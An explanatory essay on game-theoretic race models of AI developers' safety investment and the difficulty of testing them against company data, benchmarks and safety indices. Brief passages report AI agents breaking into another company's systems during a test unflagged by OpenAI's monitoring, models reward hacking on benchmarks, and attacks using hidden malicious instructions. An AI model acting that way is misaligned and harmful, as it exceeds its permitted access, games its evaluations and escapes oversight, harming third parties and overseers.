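# Testing game-theoretic models of AI developers' safety investment

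## What the models claim

Game-theoretic models of AI safety investment describe mathematically how competing developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) divide their effort between moving fast and preventing harm. The developers, who are the players in the game, are companies or state projects. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that a developer puts toward lowering the chance of harm instead of moving faster.

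Race models are games in which coming first brings a large reward and safety work slows a developer down. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut its safety work, and its rivals have a reason to follow. Formal versions go back at least to 2013, and economists, political scientists and evolutionary theorists have since built many more. Their conclusions conflict. In some models, developers would be safer knowing less about one another's progress, while in others they would be safer knowing more. A government weighing mergers, disclosure rules or limits on computing power would reach different conclusions depending on which model it used. Researchers have looked for evidence in laboratory games (including one in 2026 that staged an AI race), company records, the history of other industries, role-play exercises and computer simulations.

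### The parts of a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is what a player gains or loses, as the modeller defines it, and need not be money. For example, several race models count dislike of a rival's success as a loss. A game also has an information structure, which specifies what each player knows about capabilities and past choices when deciding.

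The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each choose between taking care and racing. If both take care, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 1; if only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. A developer gets more by racing whether the other takes care (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so racing is a dominant strategy. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had taken care.

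Any other numbers in the same order would give the same result. This is useful for testing, because nobody can work out a developer's payoffs from its accounts, and the figures in race models mostly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale. A test can check a directional prediction, which is a claim that an outcome rises or falls when one condition changes, without specifying by how much.

### A race that the best score always wins

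*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed, randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The probability that no disaster follows equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

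A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity is how much less a team gets when a rival wins safely than when it wins safely itself. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with enmity 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the team behind can either let the leader win or overtake it. Letting the leader win gives the team behind an expected payoff of half the leader's safety level, S, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability S and a rival's success is worth 0.5. To overtake, it must make up the gap of 0.2 by setting its own safety just below S − 0.2, which is then both its chance of success and its expected payoff. Overtaking is no better than letting the leader win if S − 0.2 is at most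 half of S, which means S is at most 0.4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the general rule for the leader:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues derive that, when information is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is total safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.02 gives 0.04. If enmity fell to 0.2, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for total safety.

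They also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They argue that the second case resembles the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The results depend on µ, the top of the range from which each team's capability is randomly drawn. When µ is small, teams have similar capabilities, and a little recklessness can win the race. When µ is large, capability mostly determines the winner. In the table, e is enmity, n is the number of teams and x is a team's own capability. The percentages are calculated from the formulas for two teams and an enmity of 0.5.

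| What the teams know | Safety level (maximum 1) | Chance of disaster, µ = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ (e × n) | 50% | 0% |
| Their own only | x ÷ (e × n − e + 1) | 78% | 19% |
| Everyone's | lead ÷ e (leading team) | 67% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest throughout, which is the finding people cite the paper for. The ranking of private and public information varies. With private information, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team's capability is low, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which remains fairly common. Private information is therefore safer at high µ, but public information can be safer when µ and enmity are both low.

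The other predictions are less surprising. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Extra teams increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, having more teams makes a weak and therefore reckless winner less likely.

### When luck also decides

A team that is ahead by a hair wins that race with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, regard this as too strong for research, where a weaker group sometimes gets there first. They keep most of the earlier set-up, with two states competing for a dangerous military technology such as powerful AI, and replace the certain win with a probability:

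chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) ÷ (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Each k is a state's performance, which is again capability minus safety. The new term, m, is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the public-information game becomes the one above, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the leader's safety converges to its lead divided by enmity.

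More decisive races are mostly more dangerous, because cutting precautions gives a state a larger advantage. When states know nothing about capabilities, or know only their own, risk rises with decisiveness (m) until it reaches its maximum. When capabilities are public, the proof shows only that risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in a fully random one. The resulting prediction is that states will put safety first early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and start cutting corners once the path is clear.

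Learning a rival's capability has two opposing effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are level cut back heavily on safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is the most dangerous of the three cases when m is above 6, and private information is the most dangerous when m is below 6. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more and cutting safety no longer brings much of an advantage. States that know they are level respond strongly to this change, while states that know only their own position hardly adjust. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information, but Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what real states know.

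The models also cover races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state's caution then protects the other state too, so neither gets the full benefit of its own caution and both choose to be less cautious.

### Developers who copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. This avoids the demanding assumption that players calculate an equilibrium.

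Two developers race to finish first. A Safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, finishing in W rounds. An Unsafe one doesn't pay this cost and moves at speed s > 1, finishing in W/s rounds. Each round brings income b, which the two divide in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes a much larger prize B, which they share if they finish together. With probability p, a developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything it has earned. This risk is private, meaning it falls only on the developer that took it. In each round, someone may also detect the unsafe work, in which case the developer loses that round's income.

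A developer follows one of three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, or a conditional strategy that starts with Safe and then repeats the rival's previous move.

The population has 100 players in the main runs. From time to time player A, whose payoff is f_A, looks at player B, whose payoff is f_B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The letter β stands for selection strength. At β = 0, A copies B half the time regardless of earnings. At β = 0.1, the value Han and colleagues use, A copies B 73% of the time if B earns 10 more, and 99% of the time if B earns 50 more. Players also occasionally try new strategies, which is the model's version of mutation. Han and colleagues assume that this happens so rarely that a new strategy has either taken over the population or died out before the next one appears. The output is the share of time the population spends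 with everyone Safe, everyone Unsafe or everyone conditional.

The results depend on how long the race lasts. In a short race, the prize per round (B/W) is much larger than ordinary income (b). Two Safe developers each earn B/2W per round. Two Unsafe developers finish s times faster, so each earns s × B/2W per round, but they keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. Developers are therefore collectively better off when both play Safe if p is above 1 − 1/s.

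Imitation does not necessarily lead players to choose Safe, because an Unsafe player who meets a Safe one wins the whole prize. The strategy that spreads more easily is the one with the higher total payoff when its earnings against itself and against the other strategy are added together. Safe earns B/2W against itself and nothing against Unsafe. Unsafe earns (1 − p)sB/2W against itself and (1 − p)sB/W against Safe. Safe therefore spreads more easily only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

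With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where safety would be better for the players but unsafe play takes over. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and is also the better outcome by the model's measure. That judgment depends on averaging payoffs per round, which makes getting the prize sooner a gain in itself, and on defining social welfare as the racers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone outside the race.

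In a long race, where the prize is remote and income per round matters most, the safe and conditional strategies do well. The chance of detection counts for more than speed. The dilemma can also reverse when the risk is low, and developers stay safe even though, on the same measure of welfare, they would gain from taking more risk. Applied to AI, the model predicts that developers who think the decisive breakthrough is close will cut more corners than those who think it is decades away. More teams make the short race worse, because one Unsafe team is enough to beat all the others.

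### Speed and safety from one budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe ("doom" in the paper) but delays AGI. If the same industry total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

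The unusual result is that above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it safely, every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. Building AGI is then worth 0.85 − 1.5, or −0.65. If a rival builds it at the same level of risk, the firm gains nothing and still bears the expected loss of 1.5. Each firm would be best off if nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda likewise explains that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway.

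More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms crosses the cutoff. UChicago Harris says extra resources are most likely to improve safety in markets with few firms, because those firms have room to pursue both speed and safety. This suggests that extra resources make small markets safer and crowded ones more dangerous, so a cap on computing power could backfire in an industry with two or three leaders.

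The models also predict that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors will slow down too. A firm caught in such a race may welcome regulation of the whole industry out of self-interest. A chief executive's request for rules is therefore hard to use as evidence, because the motive may be public spirit or a wish for relief from pressure. This is a case of observational equivalence, where two different models predict the same behaviour, so the data cannot show which is right.

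### Safety without a race

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a large language model to several firms competing for the same customers. Nobody in this market is trying to be first. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The paper considers harms on that scale and leaves out catastrophic risk.

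The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and last of all the firms choose how much to produce. Accidents cost the firms money, and the provider feels those costs only through the fee it can negotiate. A firm's own investment, counted in training examples, is

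k = target − n^ρ, or zero if the provider has already met the target.

Here n is the provider's safety data and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well those data carry over to the firm's own task. The target is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)). The letters have new meanings here: b is the penalty for having too little safety data, β is how quickly accidents fall as data increase, A is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its costs, and λ is the price of one more example. A firm keeps investing until the next example costs as much as it saves.

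Firms free-ride on the provider. If a firm wants a total of 100 and the provider's work is worth 30 to it, the firm adds 70. If the provider raises its contribution to 60, the firm cuts its own to 40 and the total doesn't change. The provider may also invest less than would be best for the industry, because bargaining leaves it with only a share of the benefit it creates. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem: the firms would gladly pay for a safer model together, but they don't when each negotiates separately.

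Competition works differently here than in a race. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. But competition also shrinks the profit each firm has to protect, so total investment falls at first as the number of firms grows. It then rises once the provider of safety work has enough customers to make doing more profitable.

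A developer can be in both situations at once, competing for corporate clients who dislike embarrassing chatbots while also competing to reach AGI first. Evidence that rivalry makes companies spend more on preventing toxic output would support Tsoy's model, but we could infer little from it about precautions that delay a launch.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Much public argument assumes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the view it opposes as a two-by-two table in which racing is the dominant strategy for both sides. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would probably be extremely unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is not in a developer's own interest,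 because it raises several risks, its rewards may be smaller than its advocates think, and it makes the opponent more likely to race.

The formal models show what the matter depends on but do not settle it. Han and colleagues' payoffs for a short race can be written out for two levels of private risk, setting s = 1.5 and B/W = 1 and ignoring income per round.

| Private risk of unsafe play | Both Safe, each gets | Lone Unsafe player gets | Its Safe rival gets | Both Unsafe, each gets |
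|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.23 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, because Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. The second row is an assurance game, because each developer does best by matching the choice it expects from the other. Both being Safe and both being Unsafe are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other. By this arithmetic, the true prisoner's dilemma covers risks from 33% to 67%. In the rest of the dilemma zone, the problem is whether the developers trust each other to be Safe.

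The type of game also depends on the zeros. In this model, a Safe developer gets none of the prize even when its Unsafe rival suffers the setback. If it got the prize in that case, the zero in the first row would become 0.60, and the best reply to an Unsafe rival would be to stay Safe and wait. The game would then be what theorists call chicken, rather than a dilemma or a problem of trust.

Racing is not a dominant strategy in the game of Armstrong and colleagues either. In the example with a lead of 0.2, if the leader's safety level is 0.5, the rival does better to overtake, because it gets 0.3 from overtaking and 0.25 from staying behind. If the leader's safety level is 0.3, the rival does better to stay behind, because it gets 0.1 from overtaking and 0.15 from staying behind. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms slow down when a rival credibly does, so racing is not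 dominant there.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for both patterns in one model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while the level of capability that counts as safe rises at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced firm passes that level, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms pause when they are slightly above the safe level and race when they are far above it. Faster progress in safety research does not remove the racing equilibrium, even when the safe level rises almost as fast as a firm can advance.

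Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game matters for policy, because assurances about a rival's restraint can end the race only in an assurance game. Experimenters can look for this difference by testing whether a player's beliefs about its rival affect its choice. Those beliefs should matter a great deal in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the dominant strategy.

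### Where the predictions conflict

A dash in the table means that a model's main results do not cover the condition.

| Condition | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More rivals | More danger, except with private information and high µ | – | Unsafe play wins at higher levels of risk | More danger | Total investment falls, then rises |
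| More information about capabilities | More danger than with none; public against private depends on µ and enmity | Public safer than private unless decisiveness is high | – | – | – |
| A closer race | More danger if capabilities are public | The same, but less so when luck matters more | – | – | No race |
| Higher risk | – | – | Less unsafe play | Firms may race even at negative expected value | Costlier accidents raise investment or leave it unchanged |
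| More resources | – | – | – | Faster arrival; danger rises or falls with market size | A larger market raises investment or leaves it unchanged |

The models conflict most sharply over information. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information adds danger, while Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is usually safer than private. The conflict is narrower than the two papers' summaries suggest. Both find ignorance safer than private information, and with public information their games coincide when the better performer is certain to win. They differ over races in which luck plays a large part. An experiment that found openness more dangerous than secrecy in a winner-takes-all contest would therefore fit both papers. To distinguish between them, it would also have to vary decisiveness, the extent to which performance rather than luck determines the winner. A third result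 favours openness. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

The models' predictions about risk depend on who bears the harm. Han and colleagues find that a high enough private risk makes developers careful. The models disagree about shared disasters, which harm all players regardless of who caused them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, low risk of such a disaster sustains perpetual racing, while high risk rules it out. *The Suicide Region* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that the race stops only if the developer responsible bears the cost of the disaster, for instance through legal liability above a critical level.

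Not every model makes a close race more dangerous than an uneven one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that a gap between bitter enemies can be more dangerous than a level race. A laggard is most willing to gamble when it hates to lose and is still within reach of the leader, because cutting corners then gives it a real chance of winning. If it draws level, the shared risk falls. A laggard far behind has little chance even if it cuts corners, and tends to give up.

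## What a test needs, and why AI developers are hard to test on

A researcher can test a race model's assumptions, its directional predictions, or its numerical predictions. An assumption might be that safety work slows a developer down. A directional prediction might be that a leader takes less care when the runner-up gets closer. A numerical prediction might be that a leader who is 0.2 ahead, with enmity at 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.4.

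Numerical predictions are the hardest to test. In a laboratory, the experimenter can pay participants according to the model's payoffs and compare their choices with the calculated equilibrium. Researchers cannot do this with real companies, so tests on companies mostly check the direction of an effect rather than its size. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) include qualitative prediction among the accepted uses of economic models.

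In a forum post about their own model, Emery-Xu and colleagues informally test the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. They point out that top AI labs regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest significantly in safety research, which they regard as defying that model's predictions. They blame its assumptions that the more capable developer always wins and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. The observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the model a leader with a long lead or little enmity takes plenty of care even when capabilities are public. We would need to measure the lead and the enmity to know whether significant investment contradicts the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against trusting any single model, including theirs, and urge readers to test the assumptions against real races.

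### Can data refute a model?

Supporters of the political science programme Empirical Implications of Theoretical Models want formal models to yield hypotheses that data could contradict. Researchers derive predictions from a model, collect data and use the results to revise the model's assumptions. Clarke and Primo, in *Modernizing Political Science* (2007), argue that this misunderstands what a model is. They compare models to maps. A subway map looks little like the city's geography, but commuters find their way with it, and it would be odd to call it false. On this view, a model is good if it is similar enough to the world for a stated purpose, such as making predictions, organising known facts or exploring a causal mechanism.

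Clarke and Primo also make a logical argument against testing models. If a model's assumptions are true, its predictions must be true, so testing them is redundant. If the assumptions are false, the predictions may be true or false, so researchers learn nothing about the model by testing them. Testing the assumptions is pointless too, because researchers usually know in advance that they are false. Clarke and Primo's example is the model in which two parties both adopt the median voter's position. Real candidates don't do this, but political scientists have learned a great deal from the model about how candidates compete.

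Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, had already suggested a way round most of this. They distinguish a model from an applied model. The theory of the firm concerns no firm in particular, so it is neither true nor false. Once an economist applies it to General Motors, its cars and their prices, its statements can be true, nearly true or badly wrong. The economist who applies it doesn't believe that its assumptions are exactly right. The hypothesis is that they are close enough, which Gibbard and Varian state in roughly these terms:

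- Choose ε, the error in the conclusions that would be acceptable.
- There is then some δ such that the assumptions are within δ of the truth.
- In any situation where the assumptions are within δ of the truth, the conclusions are within ε of it.

Evidence can count for or against the claim that a model is approximately true. Clarke and Primo answer that in a deductive system "approximately true" means false, and they are right that a small error in an assumption can produce a large one in the conclusion. But researchers can investigate how much damage an error does. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the better performer always wins, which is surely false. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results converge on theirs as races become more decisive, so the assumption does little harm when the better performer almost always wins, but it may mislead when luck matters.

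The economist Milton Friedman held that only the accuracy of a theory's conclusions matters. Gibbard and Varian object that economists often use models to extrapolate to new situations, where past accuracy is a guide only if it resulted from assumptions that were nearly right. This objection is especially strong for race models, since governments would use them to judge untried disclosure rules and limits on computing power.

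Race models are closer to what Gibbard and Varian call caricatures, which deliberately exaggerate one feature to isolate its effect. Researchers can check a caricature by modeling the same feature in a different way and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. The prediction that more rivals mean more danger does fairly well on this check, because it appears, with some exceptions, in an equilibrium model, an evolutionary model and a model of budgets. The predictions about information do badly. All three models assume that safety work slows developers down, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption, and researchers have to check it directly.

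A test on AI developers therefore needs an applied model. The researcher has to specify which companies are the players and what counts as their lead and their safety investment, preferably before looking at the data. The result also has to be unexpected under at least one competing explanation. Even then, the statistical model may be unreliable. Primo told Inside Higher Ed that such models rest on many assumptions of their own and are in many respects more fragile than the theories they are used to judge.

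### Six firms make twenty assignments

Suppose a rival's release threatens the products of only three of six frontier developers. A researcher records how much each of the six then shortens its safety testing, and wants to know whether the release made a difference.

An exact test starts from the supposition that it made none. Each firm would then have shortened its testing by the same amount whether or not the release threatened it, and any three of the six could equally well have been the threatened ones. The number of ways to choose three firms from six is

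6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20.

The strongest possible result is that the three threatened firms made the three largest cuts. One assignment in 20 produces that pattern by chance, so the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the release had no effect, is 1/20, or 0.05. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05, so even the strongest possible result falls short. If one unthreatened firm cuts slightly more than one of the threatened firms, the p-value doubles to 0.10.

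| Firms threatened and not threatened | Possible assignments | Lowest one-sided p-value | If one neighbouring pair is out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Adding companies to a test helps only if they are in the same race. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades the non-profit publishes twice a year, covers nine companies. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index although DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection. A weaker developer might respond to a rival's release quite differently from a leader.

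Counting releases instead of firms gives a larger number, but not nearly as much more information. If six firms each release ten models, and the safety measures for any two models from the same firm have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 releases are worth only

60 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 11

independent observations for estimating an average. This still assumes that the firms are independent of one another, which they aren't. They watch each other's releases, hire from the same pool of researchers and face the same new laws. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A researcher who counted these as five separate responses to competition would be counting one legal deadline five times.

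A major release also threatens the firms in the "unthreatened" group to some extent. Every frontier developer learns of it within hours, so a researcher can at most compare firms that it affects more with firms that it affects less. In a race model, the firms' choices are best replies to one another and together make up a single equilibrium, so for some predictions six firms in one race count as only one observation. To test whether races with more competitors are more dangerous, for example, a researcher would need several races.

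### The disaster has not happened

Race models make predictions about the probability of disaster, and no disaster of the kind they describe has occurred. This puts only a loose upper limit on the probability. If 60 comparable releases have passed without catastrophe, a risk of nearly 5% per release is still consistent with the data at 95% confidence. The releases also aren't really comparable, since the concern is that more capable systems will be more dangerous than the ones already released.

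Even a long record of disasters would provide only weak evidence about these models. In one case covered by Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the chance of disaster is 19% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when they know everyone's. Detecting this difference with 80% probability at the conventional significance level would take about 1,600 races of each kind.

Tests therefore cover safety investment but not its link to risk. Armstrong and colleagues build that link into their definition of safety rather than deriving it.

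Smaller incidents are an imperfect substitute because their count depends on how hard developers look for them. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents breaking into another company's systems during a test. A developer that spent more on monitoring would probably find and report more incidents, and so might look less safe.

### One safety level, two explanations

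In the public-information model, the leading developer's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Even if a researcher could measure that safety level, they could not infer the lead or the enmity from it alone. A level of 0.4 could mean a lead of 0.2 with enmity at 0.5, where the developer is only slightly ahead of a rival whose success it could tolerate. It could also mean a lead of 0.4 with enmity at 1, where the developer is well ahead of a rival whose victory it regards as no better than a disaster.

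They would respond differently to the same event, though. If the rival gained 0.1, the first leader's safety would fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, and the second's to 0.3 ÷ 1, or 0.3. Lowering enmity by 0.25 would raise the first leader's safety to 0.8 but the second's only to about 0.53. A government choosing between lowering enmity through diplomacy and slowing the rival would want to know which leader it was dealing with.

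A researcher can separate the two explanations by measuring the lead independently, or by finding an event that changes the lead by a known amount without changing enmity. Both are hard with existing data. Benchmark scores show who is ahead, but a ten-point lead has no agreed equivalent in the model. Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter sets both the lead and the enmity.

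The directional prediction is easier to test because it holds at any level of enmity. A shorter lead means less safety, as long as enmity stays constant and the leader was not so far ahead that its safety stays at the maximum. But other models can predict the same change. If a developer expands its safety team just after a rival has a setback, the cause could be the longer lead, as in a race model, or customers who have seen the rival's accidents and now expect more care, as in Tsoy's model. A researcher would have to look at what the new staff do, since work that delays a release fits the race explanation and work that makes chatbots more reliable fits the commercial one.

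### What the available measures record

The race models define safety investment by how much it slows a developer down. Few published figures measure this slowdown, and most of those come from the developers themselves.

**Spending and computing power.** The most detailed financial accounts from a frontier developer are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Of the 2026 total, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, and notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.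 That $5.93 billion presumably includes computing power for safety research as well as for making models more capable.

Such rapid growth also makes total safety spending misleading. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concerns safety's share of the budget. If a company had put 10% of the 2025 sum and 5% of the 2026 sum into safety, that share would have halved while its safety spending nearly doubled, from $233 million to $448 million.

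OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and technical work on "AI resilience". In March 2026, the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months. The sum does not separate AI work from health research, and grants to outside researchers do not slow OpenAI's own releases.

**Staff.** The institute's 2026 survey asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". Z.ai described that team's job as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's restrictions. Tsoy's model covers this sort of work, so the survey's only headcount is little help in measuring precautions that would make a developer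 lose its place in a race.

Time spent testing before a release comes closest to safety as defined in the models, because it delays the product. The survey asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release, and two companies chose "more than two weeks", the middle of five options. These answers cover one evaluator's access for one release. They don't show how much longer the company would have tested without competitors, and two weeks with a restricted version of a model may be less useful than a few days with full access. OpenAI also answered that outside testers finished after the model was already in broad use within the company, so testing done before public release can still come after the risk has begun.

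Developers publish reports on their models' dangerous capabilities, but a report may describe a slightly different system from the one in use. Google DeepMind told the institute that its summary document did not mention very minor changes it had made to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing that Gioino covered that published evaluations may not represent how developers have used the models, particularly inside their own companies.

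Independent testing avoids some of this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the safety company Gray Swan. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a benchmark of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, with attackers succeeding against it 2.3% of the time. These scores don't measure investment, because a developer can score well after spending little if the problem is easy for its model, or score poorly after spending heavily. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, although it developed 12 other new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open model did worst at resisting hidden instructions.

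**Company indices.** Seven experts graded the companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's index, using public documents and the survey. The overall score is an average on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
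| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The falling grades do not establish a race to the bottom, because the institute added indicators for major incidents and military use between the two editions, so the same conduct could earn a different grade. xAI also declined, for the first time, to answer the survey, and answering is one of the 37 indicators. The graders apply their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores. One of the seven graders, Robert Trager, joined for this edition and co-wrote the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

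The larger difficulty is that the Future of Life Institute's index rewards openness as well as precaution. A company can improve its grade by publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot, which barely slows development. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice, and that it cannot verify companies' claims or assess what they spend on protecting their models from theft.

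**Whether companies keep their commitments.** A promise that a company drops when a rival catches up is more useful for testing a race model than a grade is. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally near dangerous thresholds, and that some made the new terms depend on competitors' behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system that governments have not yet replaced.

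Under a race model, we would expect companies to make pledges that depend on what their rivals do. But a company might also write such a pledge if it wanted to abandon an expensive promise for other reasons and blame its competitors. The wording alone cannot show which explanation is right, though evidence about how the company reached its decision might.

A company can also improve its compliance by deleting promises it would otherwise break, so researchers who check conduct against promises have to record changes to the text as well as breaches of it. Companies' self-assessments can't replace this checking. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, while OpenAI said that its own implementation was still in progress, but the graders gave OpenAI's framework a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C.

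### What disclosure and auditors could add

A legal duty to disclose can reveal safety decisions, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay is a safety investment in the models' sense, and researchers could compare its timing with rivals' progress.

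A prospectus is written for investors, however, which introduces its own bias. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic wants to look as normal as possible and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a prospectus may understate safety investment where a company's safety report would overstate it. Prospectuses also cover AI developers unevenly. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has filed only confidentially and will not sell shares in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to larger companies whose accounts serve other purposes.

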